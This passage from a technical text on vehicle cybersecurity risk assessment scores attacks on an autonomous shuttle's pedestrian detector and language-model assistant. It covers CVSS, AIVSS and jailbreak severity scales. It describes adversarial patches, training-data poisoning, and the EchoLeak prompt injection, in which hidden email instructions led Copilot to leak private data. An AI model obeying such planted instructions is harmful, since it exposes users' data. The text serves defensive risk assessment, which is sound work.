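Three of the four decisions at risk 5 are fairly straightforward. The shuttle has to slow down anyway when its view is blocked, and the developer can reject the unlimited assistant before building it and replace the base model at some expense. If the shuttle slows down, the van causes a delay with a risk of 3 instead of a collision. The developer can accept that risk because badly parked vans cause the same delay every day.

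The patch is the difficult case, because even with good test results the risk is 4, and getting to 2 takes at least 25 points. Hardening the network is unlikely to achieve that. An emergency brake that uses a different type of sensor has a better chance, because the attacker would have to defeat both systems, but the developer can't claim the points until testers have attacked the two together. Until then, the developer could put an attendant with a brake lever on board. The matrix has no entry for controllability, so the risk value would stay at 5, and the developer would have to explain in the record why it is running the service anyway.

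The delay caused through the assistant stays at 3. The developer can justify the exception if the software caps the number of extra stops, because a passenger could cause the same delay with the stop button.

Of the two retained collision risks, the one involving the speed limiter is closer to requiring action. Its feasibility rating can lose only 2 of its 27 points and still be very low, while the rating for the training data can lose 12 of its 37. If the developer shared the limiter's design documents with a supplier under a non-disclosure agreement, the score for knowledge of the target would fall from 7 points to 3, reducing the total to 23. Feasibility would then rise to low and the risk would be 3, so the developer would have to act.

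## Scoring reported vulnerabilities with CVSS and its AI extensions

The shuttle's risk values come from attack paths that its developer thought of. Once the shuttle is in service, others will report flaws too. A researcher may use an adversarial patch to hide a dummy from the camera, or a supplier may announce a bug in a software library. Such reports often include a CVSS score, and the assessor has to decide what that score means for safety.

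### What the full score adds

Annex G uses only the exploitability part of CVSS. The full base score adds impact, which is the loss of confidentiality, integrity and availability. In version 3.1, each of the three gets 0 for no loss, 0.22 for a low loss and 0.56 for a high one. The impact is then

6.42 × (1 − (1 − c) × (1 − i) × (1 − a))

where c, i and a are the three values. The base score is the sum of impact and exploitability, rounded up to one decimal place. If the attack also harms something beyond the vulnerable component, the scope has "changed" and a slightly different formula gives a higher score.

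The patch in Path A makes the detector's output wrong, so the integrity loss is high, while the confidentiality and availability losses are zero. This gives an impact score of 3.60. If the scorer classes the patch as an adjacent attack, its exploitability score is 2.84 and its base score is 6.5 (medium). The base score rises to 7.4 (high) if the scorer also treats the brakes as a separate component that the detector's error affects. Classing the patch as a physical attack lowers the two base scores to 4.6 and 5.3.

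This calculation doesn't include the danger to the pedestrian. If a shopping centre used the same detector to count visitors, the same patch would also score 6.5. FIRST, which maintains CVSS, therefore describes the base score as a measure of severity, not risk. The base score also leaves out whether anyone is using the attack and how much the affected system matters to its owner, but optional threat and environmental metrics can add this information.

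In version 4.0, the environmental metrics also let an organisation record that an attack could seriously injure someone, which raises the score. The base score can't include this, because the supplier who assigns it may not know whether a detector will be used in a shuttle or a shopping centre.

### What an identifier would refer to

In its March 2020 note on crafted inputs, VU#425163, CERT/CC warned that an attacker who can interact with a neural network can always fool it. CERT/CC said it knew of no specific practical solution. Yet every field in the note's CVSS vector, the string of letters that records a scorer's choices, is blank, and the base score is 0.

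The 0 means that nobody scored the flaw. CERT/CC classed it as a vulnerability in an algorithm, whose impact depends on the system that uses the algorithm, so there was no particular product to score. A spreadsheet that imports only the number would rank this flaw last, so an assessor should record it as "not scored".

*On managing vulnerabilities in AI/ML systems* (Spring, Galyardt and colleagues, 2020), which shares three writers with the note, examines what would happen if flaws in machine learning got identifiers in CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures), the main public catalogue of security flaws. A flaw without an identifier is easy to overlook because the US National Vulnerability Database accepts only flaws that have one, and US agencies usually take an instruction to patch all known vulnerabilities to mean those in the database. Commercial scanners also tend to work out which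 version of a product is installed and look up the identifiers for that version.

The CVE rules can cover model flaws because they don't strictly define a vulnerability. If a product's owner considers something a vulnerability, it counts as one. Otherwise, the organisations that assign identifiers (about 120 in 2020) have wide discretion.

Deciding what the identifier should refer to is harder. Spring and colleagues distinguish flaws in configurations, implementations, protocols and algorithms. Programming errors in machine-learning libraries are implementation flaws, which the catalogue already handles well. It also has a precedent for algorithms, an identifier for a weakness in the MD5 hash function. Under the rules, products that share a protocol or similar specification share one identifier only if there is no secure way to use that specification.

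A single identifier for all these networks would be useless to the shuttle's operator, though CERT/CC's warning that an attacker can always fool them might justify one. Nearly every camera system with a neural network would have it, and no update would remove it. An identifier for one version of the shuttle's detector would show which vehicles are affected. If the flaw comes from a public base model, other developers who built on that model could also learn of the flaw from an identifier for it. Either way, the developer has to number each set of trained weights, as it would number software releases.

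The identifier may also stay open for a long time. Spring and colleagues define a fix as removing the vulnerable code or retiring the system, and a mitigation as reducing the impact without removing the code. By these definitions, an emergency brake that doesn't rely on the camera only mitigates the patch attack.

### An email filter and an office assistant

Some attacks on learned models do have CVE identifiers and CVSS scores. CVE-2019-20634 concerns Proofpoint's email filter, which wrote its machine-learning scores into the headers of the emails it processed. Two researchers used these scores to carry out a text version of the substitute attack from Path A. They trained a copy of the filter on the scores they had collected and used the copy to find which words make an email look harmless.

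The National Vulnerability Database gave the email filter's flaw a low score of 3.7. The scorer rated the attack complexity high and the loss of integrity low. With low complexity, the score would have been 5.3. Neither score accounts for what a malicious email does after delivery, although the purpose of the attack is to get such emails delivered. The flaw was fairly easy to catalogue because it involved a named product and a specific mistake, which was exposing the filter's scores. Hiding those scores would make the filter harder to copy, but it wouldn't change how the filter responds to the words an attacker uses.

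EchoLeak (CVE-2025-32711) was an indirect prompt injection against Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that can read a user's email and documents. The attacker sent the user an email with hidden instructions. When the user later asked a related question, Copilot could retrieve the email, follow the instructions and leak private data to the attacker through a link that loaded automatically.

Microsoft scored it 9.3, which is critical, while the National Vulnerability Database gave 7.5, which is high. Both used version 3.1 and agreed that the attack works over a network, has low complexity, needs no privileges and causes a high loss of confidentiality. They disagreed about two other entries:

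| Entries for EchoLeak | Base score |
|---|---|
| Scope unchanged, no loss of integrity (the database) | 7.5 |
| Scope changed, no loss of integrity | 8.6 |
| Scope changed, low loss of integrity (Microsoft) | 9.3 |

Most of the gap comes from whether the data Copilot can reach belongs to the vulnerable component or a different one. Whether the roadside patch scores 6.5 or 7.4 depends on the same distinction. CVSS 4.0 replaces the Scope metric with separate impact ratings for the vulnerable system and for any others the attack affects, so the scorer must at least state where the harm occurs.

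Both EchoLeak scorers also entered "none" for user interaction, although the user had to ask Copilot something. In Path C, a passenger's question about events counted as user interaction, which made the CVSS-based feasibility rating medium. If Path C were scored the way EchoLeak was, its exploitability would be 3.89 instead of 2.84 and its rating would be high. Scoring it that way is reasonable for an assistant whose only purpose is to answer questions, because the attacker only has to wait for normal use.

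Such disagreements will be harder to spot in future. NIST (2026), which runs the National Vulnerability Database, announced in April that it would no longer routinely add its own severity score if the organisation that submitted the flaw had already provided one. That organisation is often the product's maker. Users can still request a separate score by email.

NIST also stopped trying to analyse every entry. Submissions rose by 263 per cent between 2020 and 2025, and NIST could not keep up even though it analysed a record of nearly 42,000 entries in 2025. It now gives priority to the flaws it considers most critical and lists the rest without scheduling analysis. Help Net Security's *NIST admits defeat on NVD backlog* (2026) includes network protection, remote access and backup products in its list of critical software types. A flaw in a pedestrian detector could easily fall outside the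 priority group, so the shuttle's developer can't rely on the database for a second opinion. The developer should check who produced a score and read the vector, without assuming that the maker's score is the lower one, because in EchoLeak's case it was not.

### Fifty-six attacks with similar scores

Mansour Bahar and Wazan found nearly uniform scores for 56 attacks on language models, covering seven types that include jailbreaks, prompt injection, model extraction and poisoning. They used CVSS, DREAD, the OWASP Risk Rating and SSVC, which sorts flaws by how urgently they need action. Systems with more general factors distinguished the attacks somewhat better than those with fixed categories, such as CVSS.

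Three language models (GPT-4o, Llama 3.2 and Perplexity) scored the vulnerabilities, and the researchers reviewed their reasoning. To check the method, they had the models score nine older vulnerabilities that already had official scores. The CVSS entries matched completely in seven cases, but the SSVC entries in only one. Mansour Bahar and Wazan attribute the differences mainly to changes since the original scoring, such as attacks that are no longer active, but such changes explain only two of the eight SSVC mismatches. The models may also have learned the official CVSS scores in training, since these had been public for years, which makes the CVSS agreement weaker evidence for the method.

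A more basic problem is that the study scored techniques, not flaws in products. A scorer who doesn't know what a language model is connected to can hardly judge the loss of integrity or availability, and will tend to enter similar values every time. EchoLeak got a high or critical score because Copilot could read private documents. The same injection against a chatbot with no data and no tools would score far lower. The study also had no independent measure of which of the 56 attacks are worse, so the scores could be similar partly because the attacks are similarly severe. The study is a good reason not to score attack types in the abstract, but it doesn't show that CVSS fails on a reported flaw in a known product.

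### How AIVSS adjusts the score

The AIVSS project at OWASP tries to account for what a model is connected to. It covers AI agents, meaning systems that plan and take actions with tools. Huang (2026), in *Agentic AI*, announced version 0.8 in March. The scorer starts with a CVSS 4.0 base score and rates ten properties of the agent at 0, 0.5 or 1:

- how far it acts without human approval
- the tools it controls
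- whether natural language drives its actions
- how much it relies on context from its surroundings
- how much its behaviour varies
- how hard its decisions are to trace
- whether it keeps memory between sessions
- whether it can change identity
- whether it works with other agents
- whether it can modify itself.

The sum of the ten ratings determines how much of the gap between the base score and 10 the agent's abilities fill:

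AARS = (10 − base) × (factor sum / 10) × threat multiplier

AIVSS = (base + AARS) × mitigation factor

The threat multiplier is 1 if attackers are already exploiting the flaw, 0.97 if a working demonstration exists and 0.5 if nobody has reported an exploit. The mitigation factor is 1 for weak or no mitigation, 0.83 for partial and 0.67 for strong.

In OWASP's first example, an attacker injects instructions into an agent that can generate code and reach internal systems. The base score is 9.4 and the factor sum is 9, so AARS is 0.6 × 0.9 × 0.97 = 0.52. Without mitigation, the final score is 9.9.

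OWASP describes the CVSS score as the "baseline risk floor", to which the agent's abilities add. But the mitigation factor multiplies the whole sum, including the base. With strong mitigation, the same case gets 9.92 × 0.67 = 6.6, well below the supposed floor. The last two columns apply the two lower mitigation factors to four of OWASP's ten examples:

| Example | Base | Factor sum | No mitigation | Partial | Strong |
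|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent misuses its tools | 9.4 | 9.0 | 9.9 | 8.2 | 6.6 |
| Water-treatment agent acts on false data | 6.9 | 7.5 | 9.2 | 7.6 | 6.1 |
| Insider poisons an agent's memory | 5.8 | 7.5 | 8.9 | 7.4 | 5.9 |
| Attacker gradually shifts an assistant's goal | 2.1 | 6.5 | 7.1 | 5.9 | 4.7 |

A score below the base can be sensible, since good protection makes a flaw less dangerous, but the size of the reduction is a problem. Scores are capped at 10 before mitigation, so a flaw can score at most 6.7 with strong mitigation or 8.3 with partial mitigation. High scores start at 7.0 and critical scores at 9.0, so a scorer who calls the mitigation strong rules out a high score regardless of the flaw. OWASP says that the 0.67 factor for strong mitigation is provisional and came from agreement among the framework's designers, not from data. Applying the mitigation factor only to AARS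 would keep the floor intact and give 9.8 in the first example.

OWASP sets the default to 1 and gives this credit only when strong mitigation has been validated and is reliably enforced in real operation. This is close to Breier and Hou's rule for hardware.

### Low base scores and the default multiplier

The effect is the opposite in the goal-shifting example, where an attacker talks to an assistant over several sessions until it gives inaccurate answers. The base score is only 2.1 because the impact is small and the attack is complex. The factor sum of 6.5 adds 7.9 × 0.65 × 0.97 = 4.98, giving a high final score of 7.1.

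According to OWASP, the agent's design causes most of the risk in such cases, so restricting the agent helps more than patching the flaw. That is good advice for many agents, but this assistant scores 0 for tools, and its tendency to be misled through conversation is almost inseparable from its design. All ten factors have the same weight, so memory and natural-language control can raise a score as much as control of a city's pumps.

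For a given agent and threat multiplier, the formula also compresses the scale. With a factor sum of 6.5 and a multiplier of 0.97, it becomes

AIVSS = 6.3 + 0.37 × base

before mitigation. Any flaw with a base score of 2 or more is then high or critical. The order of two flaws in the same agent changes only if the scorer gives them different factors or multipliers. In OWASP's ten examples, the base scores cover all four bands from low to critical, but the final scores are all high or critical. OWASP advises treating scores within a band as equal and never averaging them, which leaves a developer with two groups. This is the same loss of distinctions that makes nearly every typed attack on a language model high in feasibility.

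The scoring also involves some double counting. OWASP tells scorers to consider every system the agent can reach through its tools when they rate the impact in the base score. The tools factor then raises the score again for the same access.

The default threat multiplier is 0.97, the value for a working demonstration. OWASP gives two reasons for setting it almost as high as the value for active attacks. Attacks on agents are often plain text that anyone can copy, and AI systems can turn a published description into a working attack. The choice makes little difference to a flaw with a high base score. In the tool-misuse example, rating the exploit as unreported would lower the score only from 9.9 to 9.7. In the goal-shifting example, however, it would lower the score from 7.1 to 4.7 and change the severity from high to medium.

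The default suits prompt injection but would suit the roadside patch poorly, because a patch that works on one vehicle may well fail on another. AIVSS covers agents and is unsuitable for a pedestrian detector, because most of its ten factors make no sense for one.

Suppose that a reported injection in the shuttle's assistant has a base score of 6.9. In the design that can only request stops, the assistant might get 1 for natural language and 0.5 each for autonomy, tools, context, variability, traceability and memory. The factor sum is 4, and the score is 6.9 + 3.1 × 0.4 × 0.97 = 8.1. If the assistant can also set the route and speed without limits, autonomy and tools rise to 1, the factor sum is 5 and the score is 8.4. The ten factors raise the score by only 0.3, although the first design can only make the shuttle late and the second could cause a death. A careful scorer would also raise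 the impact on other systems for the second design, which would increase its base score. Both designs would still be rated at least high, while their risk values in the TARA are 3 and 5.

### Scores for jailbreaks

AI companies are developing separate scales for jailbreaks. *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* (Resilient Cyber, 2026) reports that Anthropic proposed one on 30 June. In November, *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* (Ferreira, 2026) reported that the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, had proposed a scale modelled on CVSS. This scale grades jailbreaks by what an attacker gains, how widely the jailbreak works and how easy it is to use.

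The draft from Anthropic covers jailbreaks that get a model to help with cyberattacks. It scores how much the jailbreak adds to attackers' existing tools, how many kinds of task it works on, how much effort it takes to use and how easily attackers can find it. The sum of these four scores gives a level from 0 to 4, which reviewers can raise but not lower. If the jailbreak adds nothing to attackers' existing tools, the level is 0 regardless of the other three scores.

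The level therefore depends on the date. Anthropic's example is a jailbreak that gets a model to find Log4Shell, a severe flaw in a widely used software library. The jailbreak would have been serious in December 2021, when the flaw was new, but today every scanner detects Log4Shell, so the level is 0. A CVSS base score doesn't change this way, because it describes the flaw, not what other tools can do.

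These scales don't suit the shuttle. A sentence that makes the assistant drive faster doesn't make the passenger any better at hacking, so it would probably score 0 on Anthropic's scale, even if it causes a collision. If a supplier reports only low-severity jailbreaks in its language model, the shuttle's developer learns almost nothing about injected commands.

### Using a score in the safety assessment

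Three reports about the shuttle show what goes wrong if the developer ranks flaws by CVSS 3.1 score. In the second report, a passenger types the text into the operator's app. The stop-request design causes small losses of integrity and availability. In the third, an engineer loads a malicious model file, and a bug in the library causes the program hidden in the file to run.

| Reported flaw | CVSS base score | Feasibility and impact | Risk value |
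|---|---|---|---|
| Patch hides a pedestrian | 6.5, medium | high, severe | 5 |
| Typed text makes the assistant request stops | 6.5, medium | high, moderate | 3 |
| Library runs hidden code from a model file | 8.8, high | high, severe | 5 |

CVSS gives the same score to an attack that can kill someone and a typed attack that makes the shuttle late, because the typed attack is easier to carry out over a network, which exactly offsets its smaller impact. A company that fixes only flaws scored 7 or higher would update the library but not address the patch attack.

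The score is most useful for the library, because the flaw is in ordinary software, the supplier can fix it, and the score helps the developer decide how soon to install the update. The score doesn't show that the harm could be a collision. The developer can see that from the attack path, in which the hidden program gives the attacker access to the training images.

For a flaw in a learned model, the assessor should use the CVSS vector and the description instead of the total score. If the vector records that the attack needs no privileges, the assessor can check whether the window of opportunity in the TARA assumes the same. A report with a working demonstration may show that the attack takes less time or skill than the developer had assumed, and the assessor can then change the points for those factors. The severity still has to come from the HARA, because no combination of confidentiality,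 integrity and availability ratings corresponds to S3.

The ten AIVSS factors are also more useful than the score they produce. When designing the assistant, a developer can ask whether it needs each one, for example whether it has to remember passengers between trips or send commands without approval from other software. Removing tools or autonomy can lower the impact rating in the TARA, as the limits on route and speed did, and the developer can verify the change without agreeing on a multiplier.

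Suppliers and operators will still ask for a CVSS score, and the developer should provide one with the full vector, the CVSS version and the model version. If the flaw can injure someone, the report should state the hazard and its severity class next to the score, because an operator who reads only "6.5, medium" might leave the patch for the next scheduled update.

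## Revising ratings as attacks improve

Vulnerability reports are not the only events that can make a feasibility rating out of date during a vehicle's long service life. If somebody published an attack on the family of security chips in Breier and Hou's gateway example, the supplier's evaluation summary would no longer be enough. The risk value would rise from 2 to 5 until tests showed otherwise, even though the vehicle had not changed.

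### What the regulation and the standard require

*UN Regulation No. 155* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2025) makes cybersecurity a condition for approving new types of vehicle. A manufacturer must have processes for keeping its risk assessment current, monitoring attacks and vulnerabilities continually, and checking whether its existing measures still work against new threats. It must report the results to the approval authority at least once a year. It must also mitigate, "within a reasonable timeframe", any threats that need a response, but the regulation does not give that timeframe in days. If the reports are inadequate, the authority can withdraw the manufacturer's security certificate, which otherwise lasts up to three years.

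Italy's approval criteria, set out in *UN Regulation No. 155* (Ministero delle Infrastrutture e della Mobilità Sostenibili, 2022), provide for an audit at least every twelve months. The manufacturer must also promptly report any change that affects a vehicle type's approval, and the testing service then decides whether to review the documents or test again. Replacing the shuttle's detector could well be such a change, since the regulation covers any modification that affects the vehicle's cybersecurity performance.

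ISO/SAE 21434 describes the monitoring in more detail, and *A cybersecurity operations approach for vehicles based on holistic monitoring* (Grimm, 2026) explains the sequence. The manufacturer chooses its sources and filters the incoming information with triggers such as keywords. Analysts look for weaknesses in what remains, check whether an attacker could exploit them, and assess the risk if so. The manufacturer then takes countermeasures or accepts the remaining risk.

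Grimm cites an industry survey that found vulnerability databases and suppliers were the main sources of vulnerability information in 2024. Neither is likely to report a new adversarial patch, because attacks on models often have no CVE identifier. The shuttle's developer therefore also has to follow research papers, toolkit release notes and the public models it builds on.

The regulation's duties continue after production ends, until the last vehicle of the type is off the road. GlobalAutoRegs' *Request for guidance on vehicle compliance after the end of production* summarises a request, made in a UN working document, for guidance on the legal basis of such duties and on what happens if the manufacturer stops operating. The shuttle's operator could protect itself with a contract that gives it the ratings, test logs and model files if the developer closes.

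### The criticism that TARA is static

Grimm and colleagues found that the standard does not explain how to update a TARA. Only a side note mentions that threat scenarios can change when analysts evaluate new information, and the standard does not specify when to update the other results. The researchers propose a continual process for managing the TARA. If a newly found weakness lies on a known attack path, the assessor updates that path's feasibility and risk. If no known path includes it, the original analysis missed a threat.

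*PSP Framework* (Oberti, Sanchez and colleagues, 2023) calls the standard's model static because its weights are fixed. It instead adjusts each attack vector's rating according to how much attention an attack gets on Twitter. The paper tests this approach on the reprogramming of engine controllers, which owners often arrange themselves. Posts from all years suggested that physical attacks were the main method, while recent posts suggested that attacks through the diagnostic port were.

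The result suggests that a rating can go out of date within a few years. But popularity is a poor measure of effort, and someone planning to attack a shuttle is unlikely to post about it on social media. The fixed weights are a lesser problem because Annex G offers them only as an example. An assessor who uses the points method can keep the same table and change the entries.

### Reopening a rating

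To revise a rating, a later assessor has to know the assumption behind each entry. Suppose the developer has added an emergency brake with its own sensor, and the faster of two test teams took ten weeks to defeat both the brake and the detector. Path A then scores (17, 6, 0, 4, 4) = 31, and the record could look like this:

| Factor | Points | Assumption | What would overturn it |
|---|---|---|---|
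| Elapsed time | 17 | The faster team took ten weeks | A published attack on a similar detector or brake sensor |
| Expertise | 6 | A team with moderate skill failed | A toolkit or AI agent that does the expert's part |
| Knowledge of the target | 0 | The attack needs no design documents | Nothing, because the entry can't fall further |
| Window of opportunity | 4 | The attacker needs a shuttle for three of the ten weeks | Used shuttles or spare units that anyone can buy |
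| Equipment | 4 | The attacker needs a moving dummy and a sensor test rig | A version made from ordinary materials |

The developer should reopen a rating after any of these events:

- **A published attack on a similar model.** It can reduce the time and expertise an attacker needs, even if the paper concerns another vehicle.
- **New public code.** Someone with moderate skill may now be able to do work that previously required an expert.
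- **A retrained or replaced model.** Test results for the old model may not apply to the new one.
- **A new data source.** This matters mostly for Path B, where a single public dataset can cut the score from 37 points to 8.
- **An incident.** It may show that an attack takes less effort than the assessor assumed, or reveal a path that the analysis missed.

Breier and Hou also reconsider a decision when the architecture or the range of possible attackers changes. For example, an operator that sells an old shuttle gives the buyer unlimited access to it.

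After an incident, investigators need data to tell an attack from an ordinary missed detection, and the regulation requires vehicles to provide it. For the shuttle, the data should include camera images from every collision and near miss.

A developer that retrains every month can't hire two test teams each time. It can run the teams' best patches against each new version and give one tester a few days to adapt them. If an attack succeeds, the developer reopens the rating at once; otherwise, the result only justifies leaving the rating unchanged until the next full review.

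Some changes are too gradual to count as events, so the developer also needs a fixed review interval. A yearly review fits the regulation's yearly report. If the developer has retained a fatal risk because its feasibility was rated very low, a review every three months is safer. Attack tools can improve a lot within a few months, as AI agents did against published image defences.

Grimm separates the people who analyse a finding from those who decide what to improve. For the shuttle, a security analyst should be able to raise a feasibility rating alone and immediately, but should need a safety engineer who isn't responsible for the delivery schedule to agree before lowering one. The manager accountable for the service then decides how to treat the risk.

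That manager needs a way to respond before a fix is ready, because developing an update may take months. Grimm proposes that manufacturers get advance approval for emergency responses they can activate remotely, such as cutting a vehicle's internet connection. Cutting the connection would not stop an attack that uses a printed patch, but the developer could prepare a mode in which the shuttle runs only with an attendant on board.

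### Three policies for a long service life

An organisation can rate attacks by how hard they are today and revise the ratings later. It can instead estimate how hard the attacks will be at the end of the vehicle's service life, or rate every attack as if the method were already public.

For the end of service, suppose that technical work takes up to a month, moderate skill is enough and confidential documents have leaked. For a public method, suppose the same except that technical work takes up to a week. Three of the shuttle's collision paths then get these scores and risk values:

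| Path | Today | End of service | As if public |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: defeat the detector and the emergency brake | 31, risk 2 | 15, risk 4 | 12, risk 5 |
| B: poison the training data despite full records and strict access control | 37, risk 2 | 30, risk 2 | 30, risk 2 |
| C: disable the speed limiter | 27, risk 2 | 17, risk 4 | 14, risk 4 |

Path B stays at 2 because the attacker still has to get a job in the labelling team or recruit someone there, and a published method makes neither much easier. The other two ratings depend heavily on technical work or secrecy.

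Rating attacks by their current feasibility avoids paying for protection before it is necessary, but the developer has to pay for monitoring and repeated tests for as long as the vehicles run. This policy typically fails because nobody revises the ratings, or because the revision comes too late to change the hardware. If a new attack defeats the brake's sensor, for example, the developer may have to replace that sensor in every shuttle.

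Rating for the end of service encourages the developer to build in protection early, when it is cheaper. However, some of that protection may never be necessary, and the rating depends on a forecast that nobody can check. The rating typically fails when the forecast is wrong or someone adjusts it to suit the budget. If the forecast for Path A were five weeks of work instead of a month, the score would rise from 15 to 28 and the risk value would fall from 4 to 2.

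Rating every attack as public needs no forecast, and Breier and Hou recommend it for most hardware attacks. But it leads to expensive protection against attacks that may never become public. It typically fails when so many ratings are high that the developer can't use them to set priorities. The developer may also stop monitoring, wrongly believing that the rating already covers the worst case. The 12 points for Path A assume that the attacker still has to adapt the method to this shuttle. Someone with a finished design would need only 1 point.

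The choice of rating should depend on how quickly the developer can reverse a decision. For sensors, brakes and anything else hard to change in a finished vehicle, rating the attack as public is worth the extra cost. Today's rating is good enough for deciding whether to have an attendant on board, if the operator can bring one back the same day.

### Evidence for lowering a rating

A feasibility rating can also fall because a defence works or because a public attack fails on the product. To lower a rating because of a defence, the developer needs the same evidence as for a first rating, namely that testers who adapted their attack to the defence had to work harder or failed.

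Lohn and Hoffman (2022) explain in *Securing AI* why the developer should also check what else a defence changes. Defending a system against images altered to hide tanks may make it easier to trick it into detecting tanks that aren't there. So if the developer retrains the shuttle's detector to resist patches that hide people, it should also re-rate attacks that make the shuttle stop when nobody is there. They also describe a winning entry in a competition to make image classifiers more robust. Its accuracy fell from 79 to 62 per cent, and attacks still succeeded more than half the time. If a pedestrian detector lost that much accuracy, the extra accidents could outnumber the attacks prevented.

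A public attack that fails on the shuttle is, by itself, weak evidence that the shuttle is secure. Lohn and Hoffman point out that attacks on models tend to be brittle and that a flaw in one user's model may not exist in another's, even if both started from the same base model. They conclude that people who report flaws should provide working attacks, because security teams may need them to check whether their own systems are vulnerable.

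With a working attack, the developer can test in three steps:

1. Reproduce the attack on the model it was made for. If it fails there too, the testers may have made a mistake.
2. Try it unchanged on the complete shuttle. A failure shows only that an attacker can't simply copy it.
3. Have experts adapt it to the shuttle, and log the time, skill, access and equipment they use.

The second step can rule out the 1-point rating for an attacker with a finished patch, but only the third can show how much work a more determined attacker would need to do. The developer should keep the higher feasibility rating until both steps are complete.

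### Path A from 2027 to 2034

The following invented history uses today's ratings and the Annex G points. The impact is severe throughout, and the operator needs an attendant with a brake lever on board whenever the risk value is 3 or more.

| Date | Event | Entries that change | Points and feasibility | Risk | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2027 | Service starts, with no tests of adapted patches | First rating | (1, 3, 0, 1, 0) = 5, high | 5 | Attendant on board |
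| October 2027 | Tests show that an attack takes experts with special equipment up to a month | Time 1 to 4, expertise 3 to 6, window 1 to 4, equipment 0 to 4 | (4, 6, 0, 4, 4) = 18, medium | 4 | Attendant stays |
| June 2028 | The developer adds the emergency brake, and the faster of two teams needs ten weeks to defeat both systems | Time 4 to 17 | (17, 6, 0, 4, 4) = 31, very low | 2 | Retain the risk with a claim; attendant leaves |
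| February 2030 | Researchers describe an attack on a similar vehicle but release no code | Time 17 to 4 | (4, 6, 0, 4, 4) = 18, medium | 4 | Attendant returns |
| May 2030 | The researchers release their code | Time 4 to 1, expertise 6 to 3 | (1, 3, 0, 4, 4) = 12, high | 5 | Attendant stays |
| November 2030 | After a software update, a moderately skilled team fails with the code, and the faster of two expert teams needs six weeks | Time 1 to 17, expertise 3 to 6 | (17, 6, 0, 4, 4) = 31, very low | 2 | Attendant leaves |
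| March 2032 | The developer plans to replace the detector | Time 17 to 4, for the new model only | (4, 6, 0, 4, 4) = 18, medium | 4 | Keep the old model until tests of the new one support 31 points |
| May 2034 | Someone posts instructions for defeating this shuttle with a printout and household materials | Time 17 to 0, expertise 6 to 0, window 4 to 1, equipment 4 to 0 | (0, 0, 0, 1, 0) = 1, high | 5 | No trips without an attendant from the same day |

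The October 2027 and May 2030 ratings change the risk value but don't affect whether there is an attendant. In February 2030, the analyst lowers the time rating to 4 points before anyone has tried the new attack on the shuttle, because the ten-week estimate was based on attackers having to start without that attack.

The entry for March 2032 depends on a detailed test log. In this example, the faster expert team logged three of its six weeks on the brake. The brake hasn't changed, so those three weeks still count, but the time spent on the old detector does not. If the team had logged only the total, the developer would have no evidence for either part.

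If the operator had rated the attack as public from the start, the attendant would have stayed on board for all 86 months. Rating the attack by its current feasibility saves 62 of those months. During those 62 months, however, an attacker who had found a quick method and kept it secret could have attacked the shuttle with no attendant on board to brake.

### The jump at one month

The attendant's departures in this history depend on the jump in Annex G from 4 points for work that takes up to a month to 17 points for work that takes between one and six months. A path with a medium rating and 4 points for time has a total between 14 and 19. If the work takes one day more than a month, the total rises to between 27 and 32, which is always rated very low. For a severe impact, the risk value then drops directly from 4 to 2.

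The monthly steps in Common Criteria make the change more gradual. With 14 points for the other four factors, the two scales give:

| Fastest successful attack | Annex G | Common Criteria steps |
|---|---|---|
| 4 weeks | 18, risk 4 | 18, risk 4 |
| 6 weeks | 31, risk 2 | 21, risk 3 |
| 10 weeks | 31, risk 2 | 24, risk 3 |
| 15 weeks | 31, risk 2 | 27, risk 2 |

The time scale affects how the feasibility rating responds to better tools. If better tools halved the attacker's ten weeks to five, the Annex G score would stay at 31, and the developer would have no warning. If they then halved the five weeks, the score would drop to 18 and the rating would jump from very low to medium. With the finer Common Criteria steps, the score would fall from 24 to 21 and then to 18, so the rating would rise by only one level, from low to medium.

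If a customer insists on the Annex G steps, the developer can add a safety margin by giving 17 points only when the fastest team needed at least two months. The ten-week result from June 2028 would still earn 17 points, but the six-week result from November 2030 would earn only 4, and the attendant would stay on board.
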